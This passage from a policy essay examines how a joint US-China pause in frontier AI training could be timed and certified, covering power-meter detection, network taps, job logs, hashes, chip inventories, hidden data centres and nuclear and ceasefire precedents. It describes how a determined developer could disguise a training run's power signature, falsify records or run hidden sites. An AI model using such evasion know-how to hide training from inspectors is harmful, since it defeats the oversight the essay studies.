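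A thirteen-hour difference has little strategic value. It is about half a per cent of a 100-day run, and no government should abandon a pause over it. It matters because an honest developer could follow its own clock and still be in breach by its rival's on the first day, when neither side has any reason to be generous. Even an hour's disagreement is enough to cause a breach, since B's cluster does about 1.8 × 10^23 FLOP in that time, almost twice the post-training limit. The amount of computation in dispute will probably grow. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* put the growth in the computing power of AI chips sold each quarter at about 2.5 times a year since 2024. If the largest clusters grow as fast, they will do two and a half times as much computation in an hour a year after the negotiators settle the text.

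The clause therefore needs an hour and a time zone. Noon on 1 March in Coordinated Universal Time, for example, is 8 p.m. in Beijing and 7 a.m. in Washington, so engineers and officials in both capitals would be awake to deal with problems.

### Cut-off dates and exemptions for existing models

Even with an exact start date, developers may rush to finish training runs in the weeks before it. If the agreement exempts models that exist on 1 March, every company has a reason to complete one by 28 February. Setting the cut-off for the exemption at a date that has already passed removes that incentive.

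The best-known example is in the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which recognises a country as a nuclear-weapon state only if it had made and exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967. Governments began signing the treaty 18 months after that date, and it took effect in 1970. A country that rushed to test a bomb late in the negotiations would have gained nothing under the treaty. Five countries qualified. India, which first tested in 1974, could have joined only as a state without nuclear weapons, and it has never joined. The date prevented a late rush for status, but it also created a permanent division between two classes of member, which India and others have resented ever since.

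A pause could work in a similar way. The negotiators might announce in January that the agreement will exempt only models completed before the previous 1 December. Training after that date would still be lawful until the pause began, but the resulting models could not be used once it did. Completing a model would be harder to prove than a nuclear test. Seismometers and air samples can reveal a test, whereas a company can finish a model without any outsider knowing. A certifier would have to rely on the developer's records, which, for a date before the announcement, the developer would have kept for its own purposes. Measuring progress would help, because "had used 10^25 FLOP by 1 December" is harder to interpret loosely than "had begun".

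The European Union's AI Act takes the opposite approach and gives older models more time. Its duties for developers of general-purpose models began to apply on 2 August 2025, but the Act, as adopted in 2024, gave models already on the EU market until 2 August 2027 to comply. The extra time depends on when a model was released, so a company that finished training in July 2025 and released the model in September got none. The release date is easier to check than the end of a training run because a launch is public. The delay makes sense for duties such as writing technical documentation, which a company can do after release. It would make much less sense for a limit on training, since no developer can reduce the computation that went into a finished model.

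A closer precedent for work in progress is an American pause in biology. On 17 October 2014 the U.S. Government (2014) stopped new funding, "effective immediately", for gain-of-function experiments likely to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful to mammals or better at spreading between them through the air. For projects that already had money, officials promised only to encourage a voluntary pause, and they made the same request of scientists with other sources of funding.

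By November, work under government contracts had stopped, while work under grants was still subject to a voluntary pause (U.S. Government, 2014). The National Institutes of Health had found 18 projects that might be covered and had asked their lead scientists to assess whether the pause applied. It was still discussing individual experiments with them and expected that the number might change. The pause therefore had a clear first day for new funding, but weeks after the announcement officials were still working out which experiments already under way had to stop. The head of a funding agency could also exempt research that was urgently needed for public health or national security. Officials had hoped to replace the pause with a permanent policy within a year, but it lasted until December 2017.

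An experiment is equally safe whether a grant or a contract pays for it. The division was based on the government's control over the money. An AI pause on the same model would prohibit new runs but only ask companies to suspend those closest to completion, which would worry rivals most.

Scher and colleagues cite the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, which dealt with half-built warships by naming them in a table of ships that each navy had to scrap. The hardest case was the Japanese battleship *Mutsu*. American negotiators wanted it scrapped as unfinished, but Japan insisted that it was complete, having commissioned it less than three weeks before the conference opened. Japan kept the ship, and in return the United States was allowed to complete two more battleships and Britain to build two new ones.

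A pause agreement could have an annex of the same kind. It would list each large run in progress, how much training the developer had done by the cut-off date, and whether the developer must halt the run, must seal it, or may finish it. Inspectors would then not need to decide what "created" or "begun" means for the runs that matter most. But to draw up the list, companies would have to tell their rivals' governments about secret models before anyone had to stop training them.

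## How inspectors could tell that training has stopped, and when

An inspector visiting B's data centre on 11 March can establish that no covered training is under way. It is much harder to establish that B stopped at noon on 1 March, because chips that have been idle for ten days look the same as chips that went idle on the morning of the visit. To date the stop, the inspector needs records made before the visit and some reason to believe them.

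Even the easier finding covers only the machines that inspectors know about. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) separates checks on the work that developers declare from the search for undeclared work, whether in a known data centre or a hidden one. Drawing on a literature review and interviews with 18 experts, it describes six "layers" of checks: security features inside chips, taps on the network between chips, sensors such as power meters, whistleblower programmes, staff interviews and national intelligence. Any one of these, if fully built, could in principle verify compliance by itself. For now, Baker and colleagues expect the last three, which rely on people, to give some assurance with little preparation. They think a determined state could probably get around the first three until engineers have made substantial progress.

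The study concerns the use of thousands of chips over several months. A system that reliably detects a violation of that size could still be wrong by days about when a run ended.

### Declarations, inventories and visits

The quickest evidence is the developer's own statement. It can be ready the same day and give the time to the second, but a rival has little reason to believe it. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) lists 28 verification mechanisms, one of which is to have five or more employees from different divisions sign such statements. American law already requires chief executives to certify their companies' accounts, with criminal penalties for lying. Scher expects the signatures to be easy to collect but useless against a highly competent adversary. They might still reveal that one team kept training after managers sincerely declared a halt.

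A chip inventory shows how much hardware a developer has and where it is. It can't show when training stopped, because it doesn't record how the chips were used, but it does put an upper limit on how much training could be happening elsewhere. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) report in *How to Catch a GPU*, using Epoch AI's data, that analysts can trace 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the company that owns them. They think further work could trace much of the remainder, leaving about a million chips unaccounted for, which is still ten times as many as B has.

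Physical inspection is the most mature method. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) concludes that it could begin immediately if governments granted access, whereas the vast majority of the methods examined need years of research first. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) also says inspection could be deployed now, but warns that it takes a lot of labour and can't provide continuous monitoring.

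The easiest check for inspectors is whether the power is off. The MIRI draft uses this as a fallback. If its technical body can't be sure what a set of chips is doing, the owner must switch them off and inspectors must keep checking that they stay off. This is convincing but expensive, because the developer also can't use those chips to serve customers.

Inspectors who arrive before the pause legally begins can date the stop far more precisely than those who arrive later. If they watch engineers shut down a run, they can record the time to the minute. For this purpose, being there a day early matters more than who employs them or whether they are evaluators already embedded in the company.

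### Power and network measurements

Training draws power in a regular pattern that a power meter can detect. In each step, thousands of chips calculate together and draw a lot of power, then exchange their results and draw less. The cycle repeats about once a second. Running a finished model for customers, called inference, doesn't produce this steady pattern because requests come and go.

In *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) tested whether a meter on a data centre's main supply could detect this rhythm. In simulated five-minute recordings, their method recognised at least 96 per cent of undisguised training runs and raised a false alarm on 1 per cent of recordings of mainly inference work. The meter needs to take at least two readings a second. If inspectors had sealed one in place before 1 March, they could probably tell when an undisguised run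 ended to within about five minutes, without relying on the developer's word.

An operator who tried hard to disguise a training run could hide it from the method in many of the five-minute recordings, though doing so would take considerably more computation. The method still caught most such runs over a full day, so inspectors could date the stop to within about a day, rather than minutes, if the operator was determined to cheat. Other work with a similar cycle can trigger a false detection. The simulated data centres also ran smaller training jobs in the background throughout, so a negative result shows only that training is no longer the main activity, which is less than a pause would require. Nobody has yet shown that the method performs as well on a large working data centre.

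Ordinary electricity records are cruder, but they already exist. Months later, a supplier's readings can show roughly when a cluster's load fell. The readings are usually too far apart to show the rhythm of its power use, so if the load rises again, inspectors can't tell from them whether the chips went back to training or started serving customers.

Network taps on the cables between chips copy the data the chips exchange, so that inspectors can compare it with the work the developer has declared. Baker and colleagues think some versions could be added to existing hardware, though the strongest would need redesigned equipment around the chips. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes monitoring the link between the data centre and the outside world instead, which means far fewer places to guard.

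Scher and Thiergart favour a blunter method, which is to restrict the network connections between groups of chips. Training requires chips to exchange much more data than inference does, so inspectors could make a large run impractical while still letting the developer answer customers' questions. They think this needs only minor changes to existing technology. The restrictions would also help inspectors date the start of the pause. If inspectors fitted them at noon on 1 March and kept them under guard, they could rule out a large run on those chips from then on without interpreting any logs.

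### Logs, code and chips that keep their own records

The best evidence of what happened before inspectors arrived is usually on the developer's own computers. Choussat and Khoja (2026) point out in *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* that AI companies constantly save logs of the jobs their staff submit. These logs can record the time a run ended to the second. But the developer controls them, so the certifier needs other evidence to check them against.

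Saved checkpoints can show that training was still running at a certain time. If a checkpoint reached a cloud company's storage at 11:10, the run lasted at least until shortly before then, and the timestamp comes from the cloud company's clock, which the developer did not set. The absence of later checkpoints is only weak evidence that training stopped, because the developer may have stored them elsewhere or continued training without saving any.

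Compute accounting is meant to fill this gap. The developer lists what all its chips were doing hour by hour. The certifier reruns a sample of the listed jobs to see whether they produce the stated results, then adds up the chip time that the list leaves unexplained. If that time is too short for a violation, the developer has shown that it complied. The margin is tight with a cluster as large as B's, which could do about 4.3 × 10^25 FLOP in ten days at 50 per cent utilisation. If B's records accounted for 98 per cent of that time, the other 2 per cent would still allow 8.5 × 10^23 FLOP, more than eight times the MIRI draft's limit for post-training. Scher and Thiergart add that the reruns need a data centre that both sides trust with secret code, which they call "a tall order".

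Inspectors can find out what a job really was by reviewing its code and data. A log might list a job as "evaluation", but if the code adjusts the model's parameters, it is training. To protect trade secrets, Scher suggests that an AI system could screen the code and report only findings that bear on compliance. Programmers already use similar tools to find bugs. It is difficult, however, to prove to outsiders that the screening covered everything and that the AI did it well. Code review by itself rarely shows when training stopped, but without it inspectors may be wrong about which activity the times in a log refer to.

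Chips could also keep their own records. Baker and colleagues think this could ultimately leave the smallest margin of error. A chip that regularly saved a protected snapshot of its memory could show that a run ended between two snapshots. However, the inspecting state would have to trust the chip's manufacturer, and the owner might have to replace chips that aren't secure enough. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* reports expert opinions on when this will be possible that range from two years and tens of millions of dollars to "total impossibility". Chips that lacked this ability when a pause began couldn't later show when training had stopped.

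### Staff, satellites and hidden sites

Scher's catalogue includes interviews with researchers about whether they did prohibited work after the restrictions took effect. Inspectors could also ask these staff when the last run ended, even if it ended before the inspectors arrived. Someone who was on shift might know the hour, while others might remember only that the run was still going on a certain day. Interviews need almost no preparation, and the Chemical Weapons Convention already gives its inspectors the right to question staff at a facility.

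Whistleblower programmes are about as easy to set up. The US Securities and Exchange Commission pays informants 10 to 30 per cent of the penalties it collects and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. The MIRI draft also offers asylum to whistleblowers and their families. A good informant could reveal both where and when a violation took place, but a lack of reports is only weak evidence that no violation occurred. Baker and colleagues note that the value of these programmes depends on how many people know about a violation and how loyal they are. Fewer people will probably know as AI systems take over more of the research.

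Satellites are most useful for finding sites that nobody has declared. A data centre with 10,000 H100-equivalents uses about 10 megawatts and needs conspicuous cooling equipment. In one test cited by Koopmanschap and Barten, software examining satellite images found every data centre above that size and missed all four smaller ones. They conclude that analysts can find most sites down to about 10,000 H100-equivalents if the owner isn't trying to hide them, and that detection gets much harder below that. If the owner is hiding them, even sites several times larger are hard to rule out. They acknowledge that their threshold rests on a single public analysis and that intelligence agencies may do better. Satellite images are poor evidence of when training stopped, because they can show that a building is giving off heat but not what its chips are computing.

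Their short summary, *Is a pause enforceable?* (2026), concludes that a pause is probably enforceable as long as dangerous training needs more than about 10,000 H100-equivalents. The risk from a hidden site of that size depends on what the pause prohibits. Such a site would pass the MIRI draft's limit of 10^24 FLOP in a day or two, but it would need about 1,000 days to repeat B's 100-day run with a tenth of B's chips. An agreement aimed only at frontier-scale runs could therefore tolerate some uncertainty about sites this small, at least for a few years. It couldn't do so indefinitely because, according to an estimate that Scher and colleagues cite, better methods have been cutting the computation needed for a given ability to about a third of its previous level each year.

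Under the MIRI draft, a party that suspects a hidden site can request a challenge inspection. The host must open the site within 24 hours of the Executive Council calling for one, and officials may search people and vehicles that leave in the meantime. But the Council acts by consensus, so the United States or China could block an inspection on its own territory. A day is also ample time to stop a training job. These inspections would be better at finding undeclared chips than at showing what they had been used for.

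In a 2026 catalogue, Scher names secret data centres as the hardest problem in verifying research limits, and Koopmanschap and Barten reach much the same conclusion by different reasoning. A careful certifier would therefore limit its statement to the sites it knows about.

### Do inspectors need new technology?

Choussat and Khoja, both at the Center for AI Safety, argue that governments could verify a slowdown now, without inventing anything. Their proposal, called Whole-Lab Inspection, would place American and Chinese inspectors inside the other country's frontier AI companies. The inspectors would have physical access to offices and data centres, and could read but not alter internal messages, work logs, code and records of chip use. They could also question staff and use AI agents to search the files for signs of a violation. Choussat and Khoja think hiding an unapproved training run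 from these inspectors would be about as hard as hiding a plane's takeoff from an air-traffic controller.

One objection is that inspectors would learn all of the AI companies' secrets. Choussat and Khoja reply that the companies guard these so poorly that a capable state can steal most of them anyway. For undeclared sites, they rely on the production and sales records of the few companies that make advanced chips, checked against satellite images and electricity use.

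Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* argues for building better verification tools. Amodo is a hardware engineering firm that develops such tools, so it has a commercial interest in them. It wants outsiders to be able to check a few narrow claims, such as whether certain chips are doing only inference, while the developer keeps its models and data private. The technology is at an early stage. Amodo's pilot combines network taps with recomputation on one rack of Nvidia chips, and another firm, Lucid Computing, has a government-funded team trying to defeat verification devices in a test cluster.

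The two sides disagree less about engineering than about what governments will accept. Choussat and Khoja agree that private, cheat-proof monitoring isn't ready, and Amodo expects its tools to work alongside audits, whistleblowers and intelligence. Scher and Thiergart point out that more access can often substitute for missing technology. It is unclear whether Washington and Beijing would allow that much access, and Trump's comments after the September summit are not a promising sign.

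Whole-Lab Inspection looks like a strong way to date a stop. Its inspectors could compare job logs with messages, staff accounts and electricity records, and a company that wanted to move its stopping time by three days would have to falsify all of them consistently. The inspectors would need to arrive early, or at least secure copies of the records before anyone had a reason to change them. The proposal is weaker at finding hidden sites. Sales records can identify a chip's first buyer, but Scher and colleagues estimate that smugglers have brought between 100,000 and a million H100s into China. Better instruments inside declared data centres wouldn't find hidden sites either, so this weakness is not a reason to postpone a pause until those instruments are ready.

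### Why the baseline comes after the start

The MIRI draft's register of chip clusters would be due 120 days after the agreement took effect, so a 1 March start would make it due on 29 June. Scher and colleagues think governments could find the large data centres in days or weeks, partly because intelligence agencies probably know where most of them are. Smaller clusters take longer to find, and their owners may have to move the chips to a monitored building.

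The draft's timetable makes more sense beside the time each size of cluster would need for a prohibited run. Scher and colleagues give both sets of figures, assuming that the chips use a fast, low-precision number format at 50 per cent utilisation:

| Cluster size in H100-equivalents | Time to reach 10^24 FLOP | When the cluster should be registered |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 2.8 hours | Day 1 |
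| 10,000 | 1.2 days | Day 1 |
| 1,000 | 11.7 days | Day 10 |
| 100 | 117 days | Day 100 |
| 16 | 2 years | Year 2 |

The authorities should find each cluster of 1,000 H100-equivalents or fewer at about the time it could first complete a prohibited run, or slightly before. They have no such margin for the largest clusters in the table. Post-training times are a tenth as long, so a cluster of 100 H100-equivalents could reach the post-training limit in 12 days, almost three months before its registration date.

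To work back from the June register to 1 March, inspectors must know which chips moved in between. The draft helps because it requires 14 days' notice of any chip transfer and sends staff to the major data centres on Day 1. Inspectors can also compare the listed serial numbers, where they exist, with sales records. But the register covers only chips and their connections, and inspectors cannot use a June chip count to reconstruct the models and training runs that a full baseline must include.

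Some preparation before the legal start would narrow the gap. Scher and colleagues want governments to start tracking clusters above 1,000 H100-equivalents before the agreement takes effect, and companies to install security measures early so that inspectors only have to check them. Developers could also make later changes to their records detectable. Software can compute a short code, called a hash, from any file, and even a tiny change to the file produces a different code. If B gave the certifier hashes of its job logs and checkpoints at noon on 1 March, it would reveal nothing about its model, but it couldn't alter those files later without being caught. Scher's catalogue contains a related idea, a signed ledger of a laboratory's code for later audit. Inspectors who arrive in June could then examine evidence from March, although a hash can't show that the records were complete or true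 when B made them.

### When an honest certificate gives an interval

The certifier will often be unable to name the exact time of the stop, meaning the last moment at which covered training took place. Reliable evidence of covered training at a given time shows that the stop came no earlier than that. Evidence that no covered training took place at any point after some later time shows that the stop came no later than that time. The certifier should report the interval between the two times.

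If the whole interval falls before the legal start, the developer complied. If it all falls afterwards, the developer was late. If the legal start falls inside the interval, the certifier can't tell whether the developer stopped in time.

Suppose the pause takes effect at noon on 1 March, Coordinated Universal Time, and B declares that it stopped at 11:40. A cloud company's records show that B's last checkpoint arrived at 11:10. Inspectors reach B's sites on 11 March and confirm by 15:00 that none of them is training. On that evidence, B stopped sometime between the last checkpoint and the inspectors' confirmation, just over ten days later. It could have used that time to finish the run that had ten days left.

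The inspectors then obtain the electricity supplier's 15-minute readings, which show that the cluster's load had dropped to an idle level by 13:45 on 1 March. B explains that it spent the two hours after the stop testing the saved model. The load stayed low until 08:00 on 6 March, when, according to B, it began serving customers from the cluster. These readings rule out large-scale training for almost five days, but they don't move the end of the interval earlier, because B could have resumed training on 6 March. The inspectors can accept 13:45 on 1 March as the latest possible stop only after they have checked B's logs for the last five days and rerun a sample of the jobs.

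The table shows how each addition changes the result for the same cluster of 100,000 H100-equivalents running at 50 per cent utilisation in the standard format (author's arithmetic).

| Evidence | Latest possible stop | Most training B could have done after the legal start |
|---|---|---|
| The visit alone | 15:00 on 11 March | 4.3 × 10^25 FLOP |
| Electricity readings as well | 15:00 on 11 March | 2.3 × 10^25 FLOP |
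| Checked logs for 6 to 11 March as well | 13:45 on 1 March | 3.1 × 10^23 FLOP |
| A fast power meter, sealed in place before the start and read continuously | About 11:45 on 1 March | None |

Without the fast meter, the certifier can state only that covered training at B's declared sites ended between 11:10 and 13:45 on 1 March. Noon falls inside that interval, so B may have kept its promise or overrun by up to an hour and three-quarters.

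In a joint pause, inspectors must also work out when both companies had stopped. If A's records place its stop between 11:30 and 11:50, that moment lies between 11:30 and 13:45. The range starts at the later of the two companies' earliest possible stop times and ends at the later of their latest possible stop times. One developer with poor records can therefore delay the certified start for everyone, even if the others kept good records.

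An agreement that needs a single date should specify in advance which end of the interval counts. The later end is the natural choice for dating the start of a six-month pause, because by then the certifier can vouch that everyone had stopped at the declared sites. Using the later end to judge whether B broke its promise would be harsh, since every gap in B's records would count as time spent training. For that purpose, the drafters could choose the earlier end, so that B counts as late only if there is evidence that it was still training after noon.

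## Nuclear freezes and a ceasefire that began on an outside body's word

Negotiators can agree that a deal starts when the certifier issues its report, so that the certifier doesn't have to work out a past start date. Iran and six world powers did this in 2015, when they agreed that the main part of their nuclear deal would begin once inspectors confirmed that Iran had completed a list of tasks. Outside bodies also helped to start an interim deal with Iran in 2014, a freeze on North Korea's reactors in 1994 and the ceasefire in the Iran-Iraq war in 1988. The inspectors in the three nuclear cases came from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks nuclear sites.

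### The 2015 Iran deal

The Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action limited Iran's nuclear programme in return for relief from sanctions. Its timetable, in the European External Action Service's *Annex V*, has three named days for the start and two for later stages. The Arms Control Association's *JCPOA at a glance* gives the dates of the first two days.

| Day | Date | What fixed it |
|---|---|---|
| Finalisation Day | 14 July 2015 | The end of negotiations |
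| Adoption Day | 18 October 2015 | 90 days after the UN Security Council endorsed the deal |
| Implementation Day | 16 January 2016 | The IAEA's confirmation that Iran had taken the listed steps, with sanctions relief at the same time |
| Transition Day | 18 October 2023 at the latest | Eight years after Adoption Day, or sooner if the IAEA concluded that all Iran's nuclear material was in peaceful use |
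| Termination Day | 18 October 2025 | Ten years after Adoption Day, unless earlier UN sanctions had returned |

The deal came into effect on Adoption Day, which was the nearest thing to a legal start, although the United States regarded the deal as a political commitment rather than a treaty. Both sides spent the next 90 days preparing. Iran took equipment out of its plants, the European Union passed a regulation ending its nuclear sanctions, and the United States issued waivers. The regulation and waivers were written to take effect on Implementation Day, so officials had little left to do that day.

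The IAEA had eleven numbered items to check, most of them tied to specific paragraphs of a technical annex. A twelfth item, further work at the underground plant at Fordow, could wait for up to a year so that it didn't delay the rest. The agency's inquiry into Iran's suspected past weapons research was not on the list.

On 16 January 2016 the IAEA's Director General, Yukiya Amano, sent a five-page report, *Verification and Monitoring in the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2016), to the agency's Board of Governors and the Security Council. The report covers the eleven items in order. The main plant at Natanz had no more than 5,060 installed centrifuges (machines that concentrate the form of uranium used in reactors and bombs), and the surplus ones were in a storage hall under continuous monitoring. Iran had removed the core vessel of its reactor at Arak and filled the openings with concrete. It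 was not enriching uranium above 3.67 per cent "at any of its declared nuclear facilities", which excludes any site the inspectors did not know about.

Amano later told the Board that Implementation Day occurred the same day "as a result" of his report, according to the IAEA's text of his speech. According to a follow-up IAEA report (2016), earlier UN measures ended when the Security Council received his findings. Neither the Board nor the Security Council had to vote on whether he was right. A Security Council vote would have given each of the five permanent members a veto over the start. A pause treaty that left the finding to the MIRI draft's Executive Council, which acts by consensus, would also let a single member block the start.

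*Implementation Day Report*, by Albright, Stricker and Kelleher-Vergantini, calls the IAEA's document essentially a checklist that gives few details about what Iran had done and leaves several questions unanswered. It accepts that the document shows the limits were in place. It also highlights a footnote stating that no enrichment was happening at the main Natanz plant on 16 January. The deal allowed low-level enrichment there, so Iran could lawfully have restarted the next day.

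The report also didn't say when Iran had finished each step, only what the position was "as of 16 January 2016". A late report would not have prolonged the deal, because Transition Day and Termination Day were counted from Adoption Day. It would have delayed the sanctions relief and some of Iran's own duties, such as provisionally applying the Additional Protocol, which gives inspectors wider access. In the earlier example, the late certificate did prolong Developer A's pause, because its six months ran from the certificate in June although it had stopped in March.

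The deal's later troubles had little to do with how it began. The United States left in May 2018, while the IAEA was still reporting that Iran was keeping to the limits. Iran began to exceed them in 2019.

### The 2014 interim deal

The parties to the interim deal with Iran chose its start date themselves. They agreed on the text in Geneva on 24 November 2013, and on 12 January 2014 they set 20 January as the first day. In a letter dated 13 January, they asked the IAEA to check compliance. The IAEA's *Monitoring and Verification in the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2014), dated 17 January, lists Iran's commitments for the six months, which included not enriching uranium above 5 per cent and not opening new enrichment sites. The agency expected the extra work to cost about 6 million euros, of which its own budget could cover only half a million.

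Amano's report of 20 January, which the agency also published in French as the IAEA's *État du programme nucléaire iranien dans le cadre du Plan d'action conjoint* (2014), described the situation that day. The agency confirmed that Iran had stopped enriching uranium above 5 per cent in the six cascades, or linked groups of centrifuges, that it had used for the purpose, and that it had begun diluting its more highly enriched uranium. On other points, the agency confirmed only that it had received letters in which Iran promised to build no new enrichment site and not to reprocess spent fuel, which is how a state extracts plutonium.

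No inspector can verify on the first day what a government will do over the next six months, so this was the honest wording. An AI certifier could likewise confirm that B's known clusters had stopped training and record separately that B had declared it had no others.

In a statement on 20 January from the IAEA (2014), Amano announced that implementation had started and that he had asked for a Board meeting. The Board did not give its endorsement until 24 January, four days into the deal, according to a February report by the IAEA (2014). The delay did no harm, because IAEA inspectors were already working at the main sites under Iran's safeguards agreement, the standard arrangement by which a state accepts the agency's checks. A new AI inspectorate would have no earlier agreement to rely on if its mandate came late.

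The six-month interim deal lasted almost two years. The UN Security Council (2016) document records extensions to November 2014 and then to June 2015, after which the parties asked the agency to carry on "until further communication". The report that started the full deal in January 2016 also ended the interim one.

### The North Korean freeze of 1994

The certificate in North Korea was accurate, but it did not cover what worried other governments most. On 21 October 1994, the United States and North Korea agreed that North Korea would freeze its graphite-moderated reactors, a type well suited to making plutonium, and the plants that served them. In return, an American-led group would supply two modern reactors, and fuel oil until the first was ready. *Agreed Framework of 21 October 1994* (IAEA, 1994) gave North Korea one month to complete the freeze and allowed the IAEA to monitor it throughout.

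An IAEA team visited North Korea from 23 to 28 November. According to the IAEA's *Implementation of the Agreement between the Agency and the Democratic People's Republic* (1995), the team went to all five listed facilities and confirmed that none was operating and that construction had stopped. The facilities were one completed reactor, two unfinished ones, a fuel plant and a laboratory for extracting plutonium. The visit came up to a week after the deadline, but the delay hardly mattered because North Korea had already unloaded the completed reactor's fuel in the spring, and a week of construction makes little difference to a reactor that is years from completion.

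It was harder to establish how much plutonium North Korea had already made. Its declaration did not match the inspectors' findings, and the way it had unloaded the fuel made the discrepancy much harder to resolve. The Agreed Framework postponed a full check until a significant part of the new reactor project was complete. Meanwhile, North Korea refused to let inspectors measure the plutonium in the spent fuel or test the laboratory's liquid waste. In March 1995 the two sides still had not discussed how to preserve the information that a later check would need. Similarly, a developer could comply fully with a pause while holding a finished model it had not disclosed.

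Inspectors' access also depended on North Korea's relations with Washington. North Korea held that they were monitoring the freeze under its bargain with the United States, not under its older safeguards agreement. When talks about the new reactors stalled in the spring of 1995, it saw little point in meeting the IAEA's technical team, though inspectors stayed at the main site.

The list of five facilities was also too short. In October 2002, according to the Congressional Research Service (2002), North Korea admitted to a secret uranium enrichment programme, which could lead to a bomb without using any of the frozen plants. It also threatened to reopen those plants, and in December it expelled the inspectors.

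### The Iran-Iraq ceasefire of 1988

Javier Pérez de Cuéllar, the UN Secretary-General, set the hour at which the Iran-Iraq ceasefire would start. The Security Council had demanded a ceasefire in July 1987, and Iran accepted the demand a year later. *Provisional Verbatim Record of the Two Thousand Eight Hundred and Twenty-Third Meeting* (UN Security Council, 1988) contains his announcement on 8 August that both countries were to stop all military action at 03:00 GMT on 20 August. Both had assured him that they would, and had agreed to accept observers from that hour. The Council endorsed the date at the same meeting and set up the observer group a day later in resolution 619 (UN Security Council, 1988).

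Twelve days was enough for the UN to get observers in place. According to UN Peacekeeping's history of the mission, 307 military observers were in the two countries when the ceasefire began, and 51 patrols went out on the first day. It helped that the UN already had small teams in both capitals, there since 1984, and could borrow officers from its long-standing mission in the Middle East. Twelve days' notice before an AI pause would be a problem, because B could finish the last ten days of its training run before the pause began.

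The observers knew when the fighting had to stop, but they could not always tell where each army had been at that moment. The positions held on 20 August were to become the ceasefire lines. The front was 1,400 kilometres long, with roughly one patrol for every 27 kilometres (author's arithmetic), and in some places the two sides disagreed about who had held what. UN Peacekeeping describes these disagreements as one of the main causes of tension along the line. An AI pause with a precise start time but no verified baseline would invite the same kind of dispute over models and chips.

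Breaches began almost at once, but the ceasefire held. In a serious incident near Eyn-e Khowsh on 23 and 24 August, several hundred Iranian soldiers were taken prisoner. By 20 January 1989, the observers had received 1,960 complaints and confirmed a violation in about a quarter of them, according to the United Nations' *Rapport du Secrétaire général sur le Groupe d'observateurs militaires des Nations Unies* (1989). Most were very minor, and the monthly number fell steadily. One side refused to allow UN helicopters, so the observers had to fly in the armies' helicopters, which could not cross the line.

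### What these starts had in common

All four agreements gave the outside body a limited set of things to check, though sometimes late. Annex V was the most exact. The Agreed Framework does not define a "freeze", so the IAEA's Director General had to explain in November, after the signing, that the agency took it to mean no operation, no construction, and no maintenance or movement of material except under its observation. Before the ceasefire began, Pérez de Cuéllar proposed a list of acts to treat as violations. A pause in AI training needs its list even earlier, because a restarted training job or a merged model can be described in many ways.

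Nobody had to build an inspectorate from nothing. The IAEA already had safeguards agreements with Iran and North Korea, and the UN had experienced observers. Other halts, such as the nuclear test moratorium of 1958 and the ceasefire between Israel and Iran in June 2025, began without inspectors on the ground. The 1988 mission suggests that a new team can form within two weeks if its task is simple and it can borrow trained people, but reading a data centre's job logs is much harder than watching a front line.

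In each case, one official spoke for the outside body, which is quick but exposes that person to a lot of pressure. Pérez de Cuéllar kept his role narrow. When asked what would happen if one side ignored the ceasefire, he replied "that is for the council to decide" (The Harvard Crimson, *UN Head to Announce Cease Fire Date*). An AI certifier would probably find it easier to be frank if it, too, reported the facts and left penalties to governments.

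Only the 2015 deal with Iran made a large reward depend on the report. North Korea's oil was due to start arriving within three months of the signing, whatever the inspectors found, and the interim deal with Iran had its own start date. Making the reward conditional gave Iran a strong reason to complete the listed steps and show inspectors that it had done so. A pause between equals is harder to design this way, because each side mainly gains the other's restraint. The drafters could still make something else wait for the report, such as a second round of obligations that neither side would accept on trust.

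The nuclear reports also covered one country at a time. A pause would need findings about at least two rivals that had stopped together. Of the four cases, only the 1988 ceasefire involved rivals stopping together.

### Where chips differ from centrifuges

Iran disabled one group of centrifuges at Natanz by removing the rotors and injecting epoxy resin into the pipes, so nobody had to return the next day to check whether it was running again. Inspectors can count AI chips and seal some of them, but most would have to keep working because companies serve customers on the same hardware that trains their models. Engineers can switch a cluster from one job to the other within minutes, so a report that B was not training "as of" a certain day could be out of date before anyone read it.

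The 2014 interim deal is the closest of the four to this situation, since it let Iran go on enriching at a lower level in the same plants. Inspectors could check Iran's compliance in several ways. They could see that Iran had disconnected the cascades it once linked for higher enrichment, and they could weigh and sample the uranium. *IAEA Confirms Iran Is Complying with First Phase of Nuclear Deal* (Kimball, 2014) notes that inspectors had also begun visiting Natanz and Fordow every day. "Nothing is dependent on one single thing only", the agency's head of safeguards told reporters in *Remarks by IAEA Deputy Director General Tero Varjoranta*.

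An AI pause could copy some of these measures. Restricting the network between groups of chips would serve the same purpose as disconnecting the pipes, and sealed power meters or resident inspectors could replace the daily visits. But there is no good substitute for weighing the uranium, because B could keep hidden copies of its model.

Timing also mattered less in the nuclear case. American officials designed the 2015 limits to keep Iran about a year away from enough material for one bomb, so a mistake of a few days would have mattered little. B's cluster, by contrast, would pass the MIRI draft's limit for an entire training run in under six hours. If a pause prohibited only frontier-scale runs, which take months, an error of days by the certifier would be tolerable, except with a run as close to completion as B's.

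The checklist for an AI pause should therefore consist mostly of steps that stay done once completed. Inspectors could confirm that network restrictions and meters are in place at every declared data centre, that idle chips are under seal, that each developer has handed over its saved checkpoints and hashes of its logs, and that resident inspectors have their passes. Annex V contains one such item, which required Iran only to complete the arrangements for future monitoring. The checklist would still include "No covered training is under way", but the certifier could base that finding on equipment that keeps recording after the visit.

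Governments could combine this with the method of 1988. Training would stop at an hour announced in advance, with inspectors already on site, and the pause would be counted from that hour. The certifier would report after working through the list, and its report would need a deadline, which Annex V did not set for Implementation Day. Iran could take as long as it liked because delay postponed its own sanctions relief. During a pause, a developer that kept the inspectors waiting would disadvantage a rival that had already stopped.

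## International and national bodies that could certify an AI pause

A certifier for an AI pause would need to do what the IAEA did in Iran, but for at least two rivals at once. No organisation has that job today. Several could take it on if governments asked them to, and four tests help to show what each one lacks:

- Mandate: a law or agreement authorises the body to declare the start, and the parties have promised to accept its declaration.
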